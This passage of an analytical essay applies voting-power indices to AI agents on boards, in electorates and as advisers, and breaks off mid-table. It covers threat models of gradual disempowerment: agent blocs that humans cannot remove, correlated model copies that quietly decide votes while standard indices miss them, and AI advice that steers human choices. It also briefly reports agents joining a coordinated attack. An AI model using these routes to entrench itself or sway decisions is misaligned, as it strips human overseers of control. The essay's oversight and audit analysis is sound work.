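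In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes an end state in which AI systems are in control and gives three reasons it would be hard to reverse. The AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complex.

The coalition model applies most directly to the first reason. Suppose the board elects its own members, and removing a member takes five votes. Four humans cannot remove a bloc of five agents, though five humans could remove a bloc of four. If the shareholders appoint the board instead, they can still reverse the change, so the bloc is not decisive for all choices. A list of coalitions does not show whether people would lose their skills or how much it would cost to remove the agents. Those questions need empirical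 evidence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

### Indices that count only minimal winning coalitions

Two older indices score players by their membership of minimal winning coalitions. John Deegan and Edward Packel published the *Deegan–Packel index* in 1978. As Freixas and Pons explain, it assumes that only minimal winning coalitions form, that all of them are equally likely, and that the members of the winning coalition share the benefits equally. If there are M minimal winning coalitions, player i's index is

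DPᵢ = (1/M) × Σ 1/|S|

where the sum covers every minimal winning coalition S that contains i, and |S| is the number of players in S.

The *Public Good index*, which the economist Manfred Holler developed, counts the minimal winning coalitions that contain player i and divides that number, mᵢ, by the total for all players:

PGᵢ = mᵢ / Σ mⱼ

*Lexicographic Ranking based on Minimal Winning Coalitions* notes that two players can have the same Public Good index even when one belongs to smaller coalitions than the other. The Deegan–Packel index favours the player in the smaller coalitions, because fewer members share the benefits.

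Five of the six minimal winning coalitions consist of the original bloc of four agents and one human. The bloc's Deegan–Packel index is therefore 5/6 × 1/2, or 0.42. The six coalitions have 15 places in total, and the bloc holds five of them, so its Public Good index is 5/15, or 0.33.

| Index | AI bloc | Each human | All five humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
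| Deegan–Packel | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Public Good | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

All four indices give the bloc more power than any individual human, but they differ on whether the bloc has more power than the humans as a group. The list of minimal winning coalitions does not cause this difference. Every winning coalition contains a minimal one, so the list determines the whole game, and Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Power indices and minimal winning coalitions*, give a formula that calculates both the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices from the list alone.

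The difference comes from which swings each index counts. In five of the bloc's 30 swings, it joins one human, and the resulting coalition is minimal. In the other 25, it joins two, three or four humans. These coalitions need the bloc but would still win without any one of the humans, so they are not minimal and the Public Good index excludes them. All ten of the humans' swings produce minimal coalitions, so the index counts all of them but only a sixth of the bloc's.

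Holler (2011), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, sets out a formula by Mika Widgrén that makes this relation exact:

βᵢ = (1 − π) × PGᵢ + π × εᵢ

Here βᵢ is the normalised Banzhaf index, π is the share of all swings that occur in non-minimal coalitions, and εᵢ is player i's share of those swings. For the bloc, π is 25/40 and ε is 1, which gives 0.375 × 0.33 + 0.625 × 1, or 0.75.

Holler accepts that larger coalitions form, but attributes them to luck or shared preferences and excludes them from a measure of power. Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, finds this reasoning incoherent for public goods, which everyone can enjoy without leaving less for others. Players who divide a fixed prize have a reason to exclude unnecessary partners, since each partner takes a share. If the result is a public good and forming a coalition takes no effort or resources, the players have nothing to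 bargain over, and there is no reason to treat minimal coalitions as special.

Machover's objection applies to the board. Suppose the bloc and two humans vote to close a factory. Either human could have voted no without changing the result, but the bloc could not. The bloc could have stopped the closure whether or not the second human joined by luck.

### When giving votes away looks like a gain

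Both indices can also give a larger voter a lower score than a smaller one. Holler discusses a body whose members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, where a proposal needs 51 to pass. Suppose the member with 35 votes is an AI system and the others are humans. The minimal winning coalitions are the AI system with the 20-vote human, the AI system with any two of the 15-vote humans, and all four humans together. The human with 20 votes has a Public Good index of 0.13, while each human with 15 has 0.20. Their Deegan–Packel scores are 0.15 and 0.18. Yet the human with 20 votes has five swings, while each human with 15 has three.

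Now suppose the 20-vote human gives five votes to the AI system.

| Measure for the human who gives the votes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 20 | 15 |
| Public Good index | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Absolute Banzhaf measure | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The human decides the result less than half as often after giving up the votes, but the human's Public Good index rises. Theorists call this the donation paradox. An organisation that used the index to monitor human influence could therefore record a human's transfer of votes to an AI system as a gain for that human. Holler and Napel (2004) report that the Shapley–Shubik index and the absolute Banzhaf measure satisfy four common requirements for voting power, including that a voter with more votes never scores lower than one with fewer and that giving votes away never raises the giver's score. The Deegan–Packel and Public Good indices violate all four.

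Holler and Napel defend such violations as useful information about how a body works. A designer cannot detect rules that make small partners more attractive by using an index that can never rank a smaller voter higher. Holler suggests that the Public Good index could indicate problems with the decision rule even where people doubt the index as a measure of power. In the body above, for example, the votes can split 50 to 50, leaving neither side with a majority.

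Holler's other main example is more troubling for comparing humans and AI agents. One player can bring about an outcome alone, while the other four need at least three of them to act together. Suppose the outcome is the release of a confidential file, the first player is an AI agent and the others are employees. The agent belongs to one minimal winning coalition, consisting of itself, and each employee belongs to three. The Public Good index therefore gives the agent 1/13 and each employee 3/13. The Deegan–Packel index gives all five players 1/5. The normalised Banzhaf index gives the agent 11/23 and each employee 3/23.

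For the file to stay private instead, the agent and any two employees must refrain from releasing it. The agent's Public Good index then rises to 1/3 and each employee's falls to 1/6. To Holler, this contrast suggests that the first question may have been the wrong one. But an investigator often has to ask who could have released the file, and an index that ranks the agent last is unsuitable for that question.

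Neither index is therefore a good measure of how much control the AI bloc has over the board. The Deegan–Packel index is more suitable when the winners divide a fixed prize. Even then, its assumption of equal shares is doubtful, because the bloc can choose among five possible human partners and could probably bargain for more than half.

### Monitoring a gradual change

Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human composition of decisive coalitions over time, because gradual disempowerment could happen without any single change looking catastrophic. Suppose AI agents take over seats on the nine-seat board one at a time and always vote together.

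| Seats held by the AI bloc | Minimal winning coalitions | All-human ones | Shapley–Shubik | Deegan–Packel | Public Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 56 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 56 | 21 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each new seat adds 11 percentage points to the bloc's share of the seats, but its Shapley–Shubik index rises by more each time. The number of all-human coalitions also gives early warning, falling from 56 to 1 before the bloc can pass anything alone. The Public Good index stays below the bloc's share of the seats from the second seat to the fourth, then triples at the last step, so it gives its clearest signal only once the humans can no longer outvote the bloc.

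The total number of minimal winning coalitions has a similar weakness. *The Potential of the Holler-Packel Value and Index* (Haradau and Napel, 2007) shows that this number is a *potential* for the unnormalised Public Good index, meaning that a player's score is how much the number falls if that player leaves. Removing the bloc of four agents reduces the number from six to one, and removing a human reduces it from six to four. These reductions of five and two are the mᵢ values used earlier. The total can also change without anyone gaining or losing a seat, as when four separate agents start voting together and it falls from 126 to 6, so monitoring requires evidence about voting behaviour as well as membership.

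Moon and Boudreaux also propose benchmarks for detecting when an AI system leaves fewer humans in decisive coalitions, affects results or determines which options people see. They suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat coalition composition as a dimension of AI risk. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Auditors would need to specify where the model will be used, because the same agents have an index of 0.67 when they hold four seats on the board and 1 when they hold five. Tests of the model alone could still reveal relevant tendencies, such as how often copies of it vote the same way.

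### Requiring humans to take part

For high-stakes areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. It matters how high that minimum is set. Suppose a motion before the board needs five votes, including a minimum number from humans.

| Human votes required | Four-agent bloc's Shapley–Shubik index | Probability that the four-agent bloc decides the result | Five-agent bloc's Shapley–Shubik index |
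|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Requiring at least one human vote has no effect on the original board, because the four agents already need a human vote to pass a motion. After the fifth agent joins, the requirement stops the bloc from acting alone. If the larger board instead requires four human votes, the only minimal winning coalition is the bloc plus all four humans. This meets the formal condition for the end state even though every human has a veto.

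Under every requirement in the table, the five-agent bloc can block any motion, because the four humans have only four votes. In *An Axiomatized Family of Power Indices for Simple n-Person Games*, Packel and Deegan (1978) present a separate family of indices for minimal *blocking* coalitions, the smallest groups that can prevent a decision. If the rule requires one human vote, the minimal blocking coalitions are the bloc by itself and the four humans together. The humans can then stop the agents by refusing together, but they cannot pass a motion to remove the agents. An organisation that wants to be able to remove the agents must also give humans a way to do so without the agents' consent.

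RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) cites a stricter principle that the leaders of the United States and China agreed on in November 2024: humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If both sides follow it, the coalitions that can order a launch contain only humans. An AI system that told those humans whether an attack was under way could still affect their decision.

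Human presence is also weak evidence of control if the human never exercises independent judgement. Suppose one human on the original board always votes with the four-agent bloc. Every winning coalition will include at least one human, but the other four humans can never change a result. If the human votes this way only out of habit, the formal game stays the same, as it did for the human who approved payments without reading them.

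To detect such changes, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. He says he sets out his own ideas before consulting a model because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. An override rate has to be compared with the share of recommendations that are bad. If managers reverse 2 per cent of an AI system's recommendations, and those are the only bad ones, their review is working well. If 10 per cent are bad and the managers miss most of them, the same 2 per cent rate would conceal a serious loss of control.

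## When agents act alike: correlation and small shared tendencies

AI agents that run on similar models may often vote alike without being bound together, which places them somewhere between separate players and a bloc. In a small body, a slight shared tendency has little effect. If each of the four agents on the nine-seat board votes yes with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, and the humans vote at random, a motion that needs five votes passes about 51.1 per cent of the time instead of 50. Among thousands of voters, the same tendency can decide most votes, even though each agent's index is close to zero.

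### How small a bloc can sway a large electorate

Penrose worked out the power of what he called a "resolute" bloc when everyone else votes at random. Suppose N voters each toss a fair coin and a bloc of b voters supports a motion. Let S be the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes among the random voters. Each of them adds 1 to S or subtracts 1 with equal chance, so S averages 0 and has a standard deviation of √N. When N is large, S closely follows a normal distribution. The bloc gets its way if S is greater than −b, so

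P(bloc gets its way) ≈ Φ(b/√N)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 10,000 random voters the results are:

| Votes in the bloc | Share of all votes | Chance that the bloc gets its way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 69% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 84% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 98% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 99.9% |

A small bloc can swing the result because the random votes nearly cancel out. Their average margin is √(2N/π), or about 80 votes out of 10,000. The bloc needs a smaller share of the votes as the electorate grows. Among a million random voters, a bloc of 1,000 wins 84 per cent of the time with only 0.1 per cent of the votes.

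With N voters, an individual's chance of deciding the result is about √(2/(πN)), or 0.008 when N is 10,000. In *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, Grimmett (2018) calls this Penrose's first square-root law and the rule for the average margin his second, and notes that Penrose did not point out how the two are related. When votes are independent, the average margin is the individual's chance multiplied by the number of voters.

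Individuals therefore have a strong reason to form small blocs. Suppose b of the 10,000 voters agree to all vote the way most of them prefer. By Coleman's method for blocs, each member's power is largest when b is about 1.4√N, or 140 members here, the same optimal size Gelman finds under a simple model. Each member's power is then about 0.057, seven times what it would be if all 10,000 voted separately. Gelman also suggests that voters would keep forming and leaving coalitions to maintain their power, even if their preferences never changed.

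All these results assume that the other voters decide as if by tossing coins. According to Felsenthal and Machover, Penrose admitted that this assumption did not fit the facts as people usually understood them. He defended it by arguing that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so voting is more random than it appears to the voter.

### A slight leaning without a bloc

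Suppose 10,000 humans vote at random and 10,000 AI agents each vote yes with probability 0.51, all independently. On average, 5,100 agents vote yes and 4,900 vote no, a margin of 200. The standard deviation of the margin across all 20,000 votes is about √20,000, or 141. The yes side therefore wins with probability Φ(200/141), about 92 per cent.

Each agent votes against the group's leaning 49 per cent of the time, yet the leaning has the same effect as a fixed bloc of 200 among 20,000 random voters. If there are N humans and N agents, and each agent favours one side with probability ½ + ε, that side wins with probability about Φ(ε√(2N)). The table shows how the effect of a one-point leaning grows with N.

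| Humans and agents, each | Favoured side wins | An agent's chance of being decisive, no leaning | The same chance with the leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 0.0056 | 0.0021 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.0018 | 0.0000001 |

These figures show how closely outcomes follow the agents' shared leaning, not whether the agents chose those outcomes. If the leaning came from training data and nobody could change it, results would favour one side even though no player had decided that they should. But if a developer could change the agents' probability of voting yes from 0.51 to 0.49, the yes side's chance of winning would fall from 92 per cent to 8 per cent. The developer would then have great influence over the result without casting a vote.

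### Why individual indices miss the effect

The agents' scores on the standard indices do not change when the agents acquire a leaning. Each of the 20,000 voters still has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/20,000 and an absolute Banzhaf measure of 0.0056, because both depend only on the voting rule.

Replacing the coin tosses with the agents' actual probabilities makes the individual scores even more misleading. An agent's chance of being decisive falls from 0.0056 to 0.0021, because the yes side now usually wins by more than one vote. A human's chance falls by the same amount. An analyst using these scores would conclude that every voter had lost influence, and would miss that the agents' leaning usually prevails while the humans vote at random.

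The individual figures describe the effect of changing one vote while all the others stay the same, but a shared leaning changes 10,000 probabilities at once. If every agent's probability of voting yes rises by a tiny amount, the yes side's chance of winning rises by that amount multiplied by the sum of the agents' chances of being decisive. As the probability of voting yes rises from 0.50 to 0.51, an agent's chance of being decisive averages 0.0042. The yes side's chance of winning therefore rises by 10,000 × 0.0042 × 0.01 = 0.42, from 50 to 92 per cent.

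Kaniovski (2007), in *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*, calculates the Banzhaf measure's error in majority votes with equal weights. When all votes share a common correlation, the error is linear in that correlation. When voters share a leaning, the error is a polynomial in the size of the leaning. Kaniovski and Das (2014), in *Measuring Voting Power in Games with Correlated Votes Using Bahadur's Parametrisation*, simulated all voting games with up to six players and found that both the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik measures tend to overestimate power when votes are positively correlated. This result is about each voter's individual power, which can fall while the group's influence grows.

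Grimmett distinguishes two kinds of influence that separate when votes depend on one another. A voter's *absolute influence* is the chance that changing the vote would change the result. *Conditional influence* is the difference between the motion's chance of passing when the voter says yes and its chance when the voter says no:

κᵢ = P(pass | i votes yes) − P(pass | i votes no)

If votes are independent, absolute and conditional influence are equal. Suppose instead that everyone votes yes with probability 1/3 on half of all motions and 2/3 on the other half. As the electorate grows, absolute influence falls exponentially towards zero, but conditional influence approaches 1/3. If the shared probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, as in Straffin's homogeneity model, absolute influence is 1 divided by the number of voters and conditional influence approaches 1/2.

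The same thing happens with the 10,000 agents if their one-point leaning is equally likely to favour yes or no on each motion. An agent's absolute influence is still 0.0021, but its conditional influence is 0.019, because its vote is evidence of which way the other agents are leaning. Changing its vote would not change that leaning, so conditional influence does not measure what a single agent can bring about. Grimmett suggests that absolute influence may suit the question of whether an individual could affect the outcome by exercising free will, but leaves the choice between the definitions open. But in a majority vote that treats yes and no alike, the voters' conditional influences add up to the average margin, so they do reflect the shared leaning.

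Success can also be a misleading sign of power. When all voters share the same probability of voting yes, either 1/3 or 2/3, a voter is on the winning side about two thirds of the time but almost never casts the deciding vote. Penrose's rule that success rises with decisiveness does not apply here because, as *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) points out, it holds only under the Penrose–Banzhaf model of independent votes.

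### Correlation without an average leaning

Agents can also tend to agree without favouring the same side every time. Suppose each agent votes yes on half of all motions, but the votes of any two agents have a correlation of 0.01. Any two agents then agree on 50.5 per cent of motions instead of 50, a difference that someone watching a single pair would probably not notice.

Correlation has a much greater effect on the total. With n agents and a pairwise correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their combined margin is

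σ = √(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

For 10,000 agents, this rises from 100 votes without correlation to 1,005 with a correlation of 0.01. The humans' margin still has a standard deviation of 100, so the agents' margin is usually much larger. If both margins are approximately normal and independent of each other, the chance that the outcome matches the AI majority is

½ + arctan(σ_AI / σ_H) / π

This gives 97 per cent with the correlation and 75 per cent without it. The chance that the outcome matches the human majority falls from 75 per cent to 53 per cent, slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

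*On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* (Kirsch, 2007) explains how votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another. In its *collective bias model*, voters share a leaning Z, which ranges from −1 (everyone votes no) to 1 (everyone votes yes) and changes from one motion to the next. Once Z is set, each voter independently votes yes with probability (1 + Z)/2. Kirsch gives the example of a country with a strong Catholic church, where voters may share a view on abortion but not on speed limits.

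In this model, if Z averages zero, the correlation between any two votes equals the variance of Z. A correlation of 0.01 therefore means that Z has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the agents' shared probability of voting yes has a standard deviation of five percentage points. This small correlation has a large effect because that standard deviation is five times the leaning in the 0.51 example.

But the correlation alone does not determine the result. Each row of the following table has 10,000 random human voters and a correlation of 0.01 between any two agents.

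| The agents' shared probability of voting yes | Outcome matches the AI majority |
|---|---|
| Varies normally around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05 | 97% |
| 0.45 on half of all motions, 0.55 on the other half | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 on 99 motions in 100; on the remaining one, either 0 or 1 | 75% |

In the last row, the agents vote unanimously on one motion in a hundred and independently at random, with even odds, on the rest, so the correlation has almost no effect. An analyst therefore needs to know both the average level of agreement and how it varies between motions. The few unanimous votes may also be unusually important, for example if they concern how much authority the agents should have.

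### Humans are correlated too

Humans who share news sources, parties or interests also vote alike. In *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, Kaniovski uses voting records from the US Supreme Court under Chief Justices Warren and Rehnquist, and concludes that the evidence "overwhelmingly refutes" the assumption of independent votes. Nine judges who hear the same arguments are not a representative sample of the public, but there is little reason to expect people in a large electorate to vote independently either.

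Human correlation greatly weakens the AI agents' advantage. The next table again has 10,000 voters in each group and uses the normal approximation.

| Correlation between any two humans | Side favoured by a constant AI leaning of 0.51 wins | Outcome matches AI majority, AI correlation 0.01 | Outcome matches human majority, AI correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 97% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 72% | 90% | 60% |
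| 0.01 | 58% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 60% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.01 among the humans, the side the agents favour wins 58 per cent of the time instead of 92. The human margin is now usually hundreds of votes, so the agents' 200 extra votes rarely change the result. If 52 per cent of the humans reliably favoured the opposite side, that side would win 92 per cent of the time. A one-point lean among the agents therefore decides outcomes mainly where the humans are almost evenly split.

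The balance also depends on the size of each group. Zwillinger (2013), in *Voting Power of Teams Working Together*, extends the Banzhaf measure to unequal probabilities and correlated voting by teams. One of its intended uses is to calculate how much more unified Republicans in the 2013 US Senate would have needed to be to match the Democrats' power to end debate. In a similar calculation for agents, if 10,000 humans have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, then 2,000 agents need a correlation of about 0.25 for their vote margin to have the same standard deviation. Two such agents would agree on about 63 per cent of motions. A minority of agents could therefore match the humans' influence if copies of one model behaved that similarly.

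So far the humans' leaning has been independent of the agents'. If both groups respond to the same evidence, the outcome will usually match both majorities. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, consider a federation in which voters in every state share a common belief. In very large populations, almost any distribution of voting weights among the states then represents the public about equally well. Similarly, if humans and AI agents share a leaning, giving the agents more votes would rarely change a result. The distribution of votes matters when the two groups lean in different directions.

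### How similarly language models answer

Several studies measure whether language models give the same answers, mostly on multiple-choice tests with known correct answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards and a set of job applications. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong, so that models would not count as similar merely because both answered correctly.

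| Data | Models | Questions per model | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Rate if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs with the same underlying architecture in the leaderboard that recorded it. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after accounting for company and architecture. Using models from several companies therefore does not ensure independent votes, and votes may become less independent as models improve.

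For the job applications, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings and correlated these differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This figure may overstate how similar the models are, because an unusual human rating affects both models' differences in the same way.

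They also simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. The firms did not coordinate, and no single firm's choice explains why an applicant was rejected everywhere. Some of this agreement may be justified, since accurate judges working independently would also rank an unsuitable applicant low.

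*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, the best single model on 90.5 per cent, and at least one model on 98.4 per cent. If 15 models were each right 70 per cent of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time. The majority's lower score than the best model's is weaker evidence of correlation than the 87 per cent figure, because less accurate models can outvote a better one even when their errors are independent.

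Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Models with nothing else in common can choose the same tempting wrong option, and models can also prefer options in certain positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with what each model's usual distribution of wrong answers would produce. It covers 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and finds that gpt-4.1 and several Claude models gave the same majority answer on 48 to 63 per cent of them. All four models answered six questions wrongly. The sample is too small for firm conclusions. One comparison had only 12 shared wrong answers, and its result was not statistically significant.

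The same work also ran each model repeatedly, which is closer to having many copies of one agent. On the questions where gpt-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, the average agreement score across runs was between 0.84 and 0.93 for gpt-4.1 and between 0.70 and 0.87 for the Claude models. If copies of a model behaved like this on yes/no motions, with 85 per cent voting yes on half of the motions and 85 per cent voting no on the other half, the correlation between two copies would be (0.85 − 0.15)², or 0.49. This is about 50 times the correlation at which the agents' majority matched the outcome 97 per cent of the time.

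*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes five answers from each model to each question, giving 25 comparisons per question for every pair of models. It divides the number of comparisons in which both answers are wrong and identical by the number in which at least one is wrong. It estimates the expected agreement from the pair's error rates and how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question, so that a pair does not look unusually similar just because a question has a wrong option that many models choose.

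That adjustment helps identify which models share a weakness, but an analyst measuring voting power should leave the tempting options in. If 10,000 agents make the same choice, their votes have the same combined effect whether they agree because of their training or because of the wording of the motion. Agreement on correct answers also counts, although error-based measures exclude it.

None of these results can be used directly as the correlation in the voting formula. The shared-error rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, and board motions often have no correct answer. Agents in use may also have different instructions, tools and private information, which could make copies disagree more than they do on an identical test. Still, the results make complete independence implausible. To estimate the actual correlation, an analyst could give the agents a sample of real past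 motions, with the instructions and information they would have in use, and record how each agent votes over many runs.

### Shared leanings, common causes and coordination

Agents may vote alike because they share a constant leaning, such as a preference for cheaper suppliers that they all acquired in training. Something may also move them all on a particular motion, such as a news report that makes them more cautious for a day. Or they may respond to one another, as when they deliberately choose their votes together to secure a result, perhaps voting against their separate judgements. Kirsch notes that the origin of a collective bias makes no difference to the mathematical outcome. The origin does matter for preventing the bias, since retraining might remove a constant leaning without stopping agents from exchanging messages.

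Vote totals distinguish some of these cases. For 10,000 agents, the yes votes minus the no votes would behave as follows:

| How the agents vote | Average margin | Standard deviation of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 100 |
| Each votes yes with probability 0.51 | 200 | 100 |
| A bloc of 200 always votes yes, the others at random | 200 | 99 |
| A common cause creates a correlation of 0.01 | 0 | 1,005 |

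A correlation of 0.01 would be apparent in the group's vote totals after a few motions, because margins of 1,000 almost never occur by chance. With the votes of only one pair of agents, it would take about 40,000 motions for the estimated correlation to be even twice its standard error. Publishing totals by group is therefore more informative than watching a few agents closely.

Individual voting records can distinguish a constant leaning from a bloc of 200, even though vote totals cannot. After 20 motions, every member of the bloc has voted yes 20 times. An agent that votes yes with probability 0.51 has about a one in 700,000 chance of doing the same, so even a group of 10,000 such agents would probably include none with that record.

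It is harder to tell whether agents vote alike because of a common cause or because they influence one another. Kirsch and Langner also describe the Curie–Weiss model, taken from the physics of magnetism, in which voters prefer to agree with the others and β is the strength of that preference. Below β = 1, the average margin still grows with the square root of the number of voters, although at β = 0.9 it is about three times as large as it would be without influence. Above β = 1, the margin grows in proportion to the number of voters. At β = 1.2, about 83 per cent of a large electorate ends up on the same side, and either side is equally likely to win. A modest increase in imitation could therefore move agents that can see one another's votes from near independence to large majorities.

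An analyst may never be able to detect such imitation from voting records alone. The Curie–Weiss model, in which voters influence one another, produces exactly the same pattern of votes as a model in which voters share a random leaning and do not influence one another. To distinguish the two, an analyst has to change something and see whether the correlation changes. Giving randomly chosen agents a different briefing or underlying model would show how much of the agreement comes from those sources. Preventing agents from seeing one another's votes or exchanging messages would test for mutual influence.

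Showing that agents coordinated deliberately requires evidence about how they reached their decisions. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined one attack, but the number of participants alone cannot show whether they coordinated. Useful evidence would include the agents' messages and instructions, and the choices each agent makes in isolation. If agents split evenly in isolation but vote together once they can communicate, a shared leaning doesn't fully explain their votes. Agreement that persists in isolation is harder to interpret, because copies of one model might independently work out the same plan and expect the other copies to follow it.

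## Influence without a vote: advice, screening and delegation

Suppose the four AI agents lose their seats on the nine-seat board. Five humans remain, and a motion needs three votes. The voting indices then give all the power to the humans, and those that sum to 1 give each human one fifth. Yet an AI system may still advise members how to vote, choose which proposals reach them, or cast votes they delegate to it. To measure this influence, an analyst has to extend the game to include what happens before the vote.

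### Advice

Hoede and Bakker proposed an index in 1982 for groups whose members influence one another. Grabisch and Rusinowska (2007), in *Influence Indices*, explain it and a later generalisation. Each player k starts with an *inclination* iₖ, which is yes (+1) or no (−1). An *influence function* B turns the list of inclinations, i, into a list of final votes, Bi. A decision rule gd then turns the votes into a group decision, again +1 or −1. With n players, the generalised Hoede–Bakker index of player k is

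GHBₖ = (1/2ⁿ) × [Σ gd(Bi) over all lists with iₖ = +1 − Σ gd(Bi) over all lists with iₖ = −1]

If all lists of inclinations are equally likely, player k's index is the probability that the group's decision matches k's inclination, minus the probability that it does not. A player without a vote can score highly because the index depends on whether the two match, regardless of how the inclination led to the decision.

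An AI adviser can therefore be the sixth player. Suppose each human independently follows its advice with probability 0.4 and otherwise votes at random. Each then votes as advised with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.7, and the probability that at least three of the five do so is

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.84

The result matches the advice 84 per cent of the time and contradicts it 16 per cent, so the adviser's index is 0.67. Changing the advice from no to yes also raises a motion's chance of passing by 0.67.

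The humans lose influence as the adviser gains it. A human's own inclination now decides the result only if that human ignores the advice and the other four split evenly.

| Probability that each human follows the advice | Result matches the advice | Adviser's index | Each human's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 0.67 | 0.16 |
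| 0.6 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Advice can sway a larger body with less influence over each voter. With 101 humans, a following rate of 0.1 makes the result match the advice about 84 per cent of the time, because a slight shared leaning can decide a large vote.

Grabisch and Rusinowska mainly criticise the Hoede–Bakker index for hiding the influence function. If three humans always obey the adviser and two never do, the adviser's index is 1, the same as if all five obeyed. They therefore measure influence on each person separately. Their *possibility influence index* measures k's influence on j as the share of cases in which j votes k's way, out of those in which j's inclination differs from k's. In the example, the adviser's influence on each human is 0.4.

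Adding the advisers' individual scores does not give their combined influence. Suppose a manager consults three AI systems and follows them only when all three agree. Each system has an influence of ¼ on the manager, but the three together have an influence of 1. If the manager follows the majority instead, each system has an influence of ¾ and the three together still have an influence of 1. The individual figures assume that the systems' recommendations are independent. If all three run on one model and always agree, a manager who requires unanimity will always follow them.

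*Measuring influence in command games* (Grabisch and Rusinowska, 2009) adds an index for *opposite influence*, which covers people who shared the adviser's inclination but vote the other way in reaction. If some members follow an adviser and others defy it, the advice may change many individual votes but barely change the totals.

All these indices require the analyst to know what people were inclined to do. A board could find out by asking members for a provisional vote before they read the advice. Without this record, frequent agreement between advice and results could mean only that the adviser is good at predicting what members already think.

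### Informing people and steering them

An adviser can change votes by informing members so they judge a motion better, or by steering them towards a result regardless of the facts. The index of 0.67 does not distinguish between the two. Suppose each motion is either good or bad for the organisation, and members cannot tell which without help. On one board, members follow any advice with probability 0.4. On another, they check the reasons first, follow correct advice with probability 0.4, and vote at random if the advice is wrong.

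| Motion | Advice | Passes if members follow any advice | Passes if members follow only correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 84% | 84% |
| Good | No | 16% | 50% |
| Bad | Yes | 84% | 50% |
| Bad | No | 16% | 16% |

The careful board passes a bad motion no more often when the adviser recommends it than when the adviser says nothing. But the adviser still has some power, because it can withhold a warning that would have cut the motion's chance of passing from 50 to 16 per cent. To find out which board is the better description, an analyst could run a trial on invented motions, include some wrong recommendations, and see whether members reject them.

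Experiments on persuasion suggest that people often cannot check what they are told. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first of these three lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that had a non-political chat.

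| Human persuaders | Humans' effect, in points | AI's advantage over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
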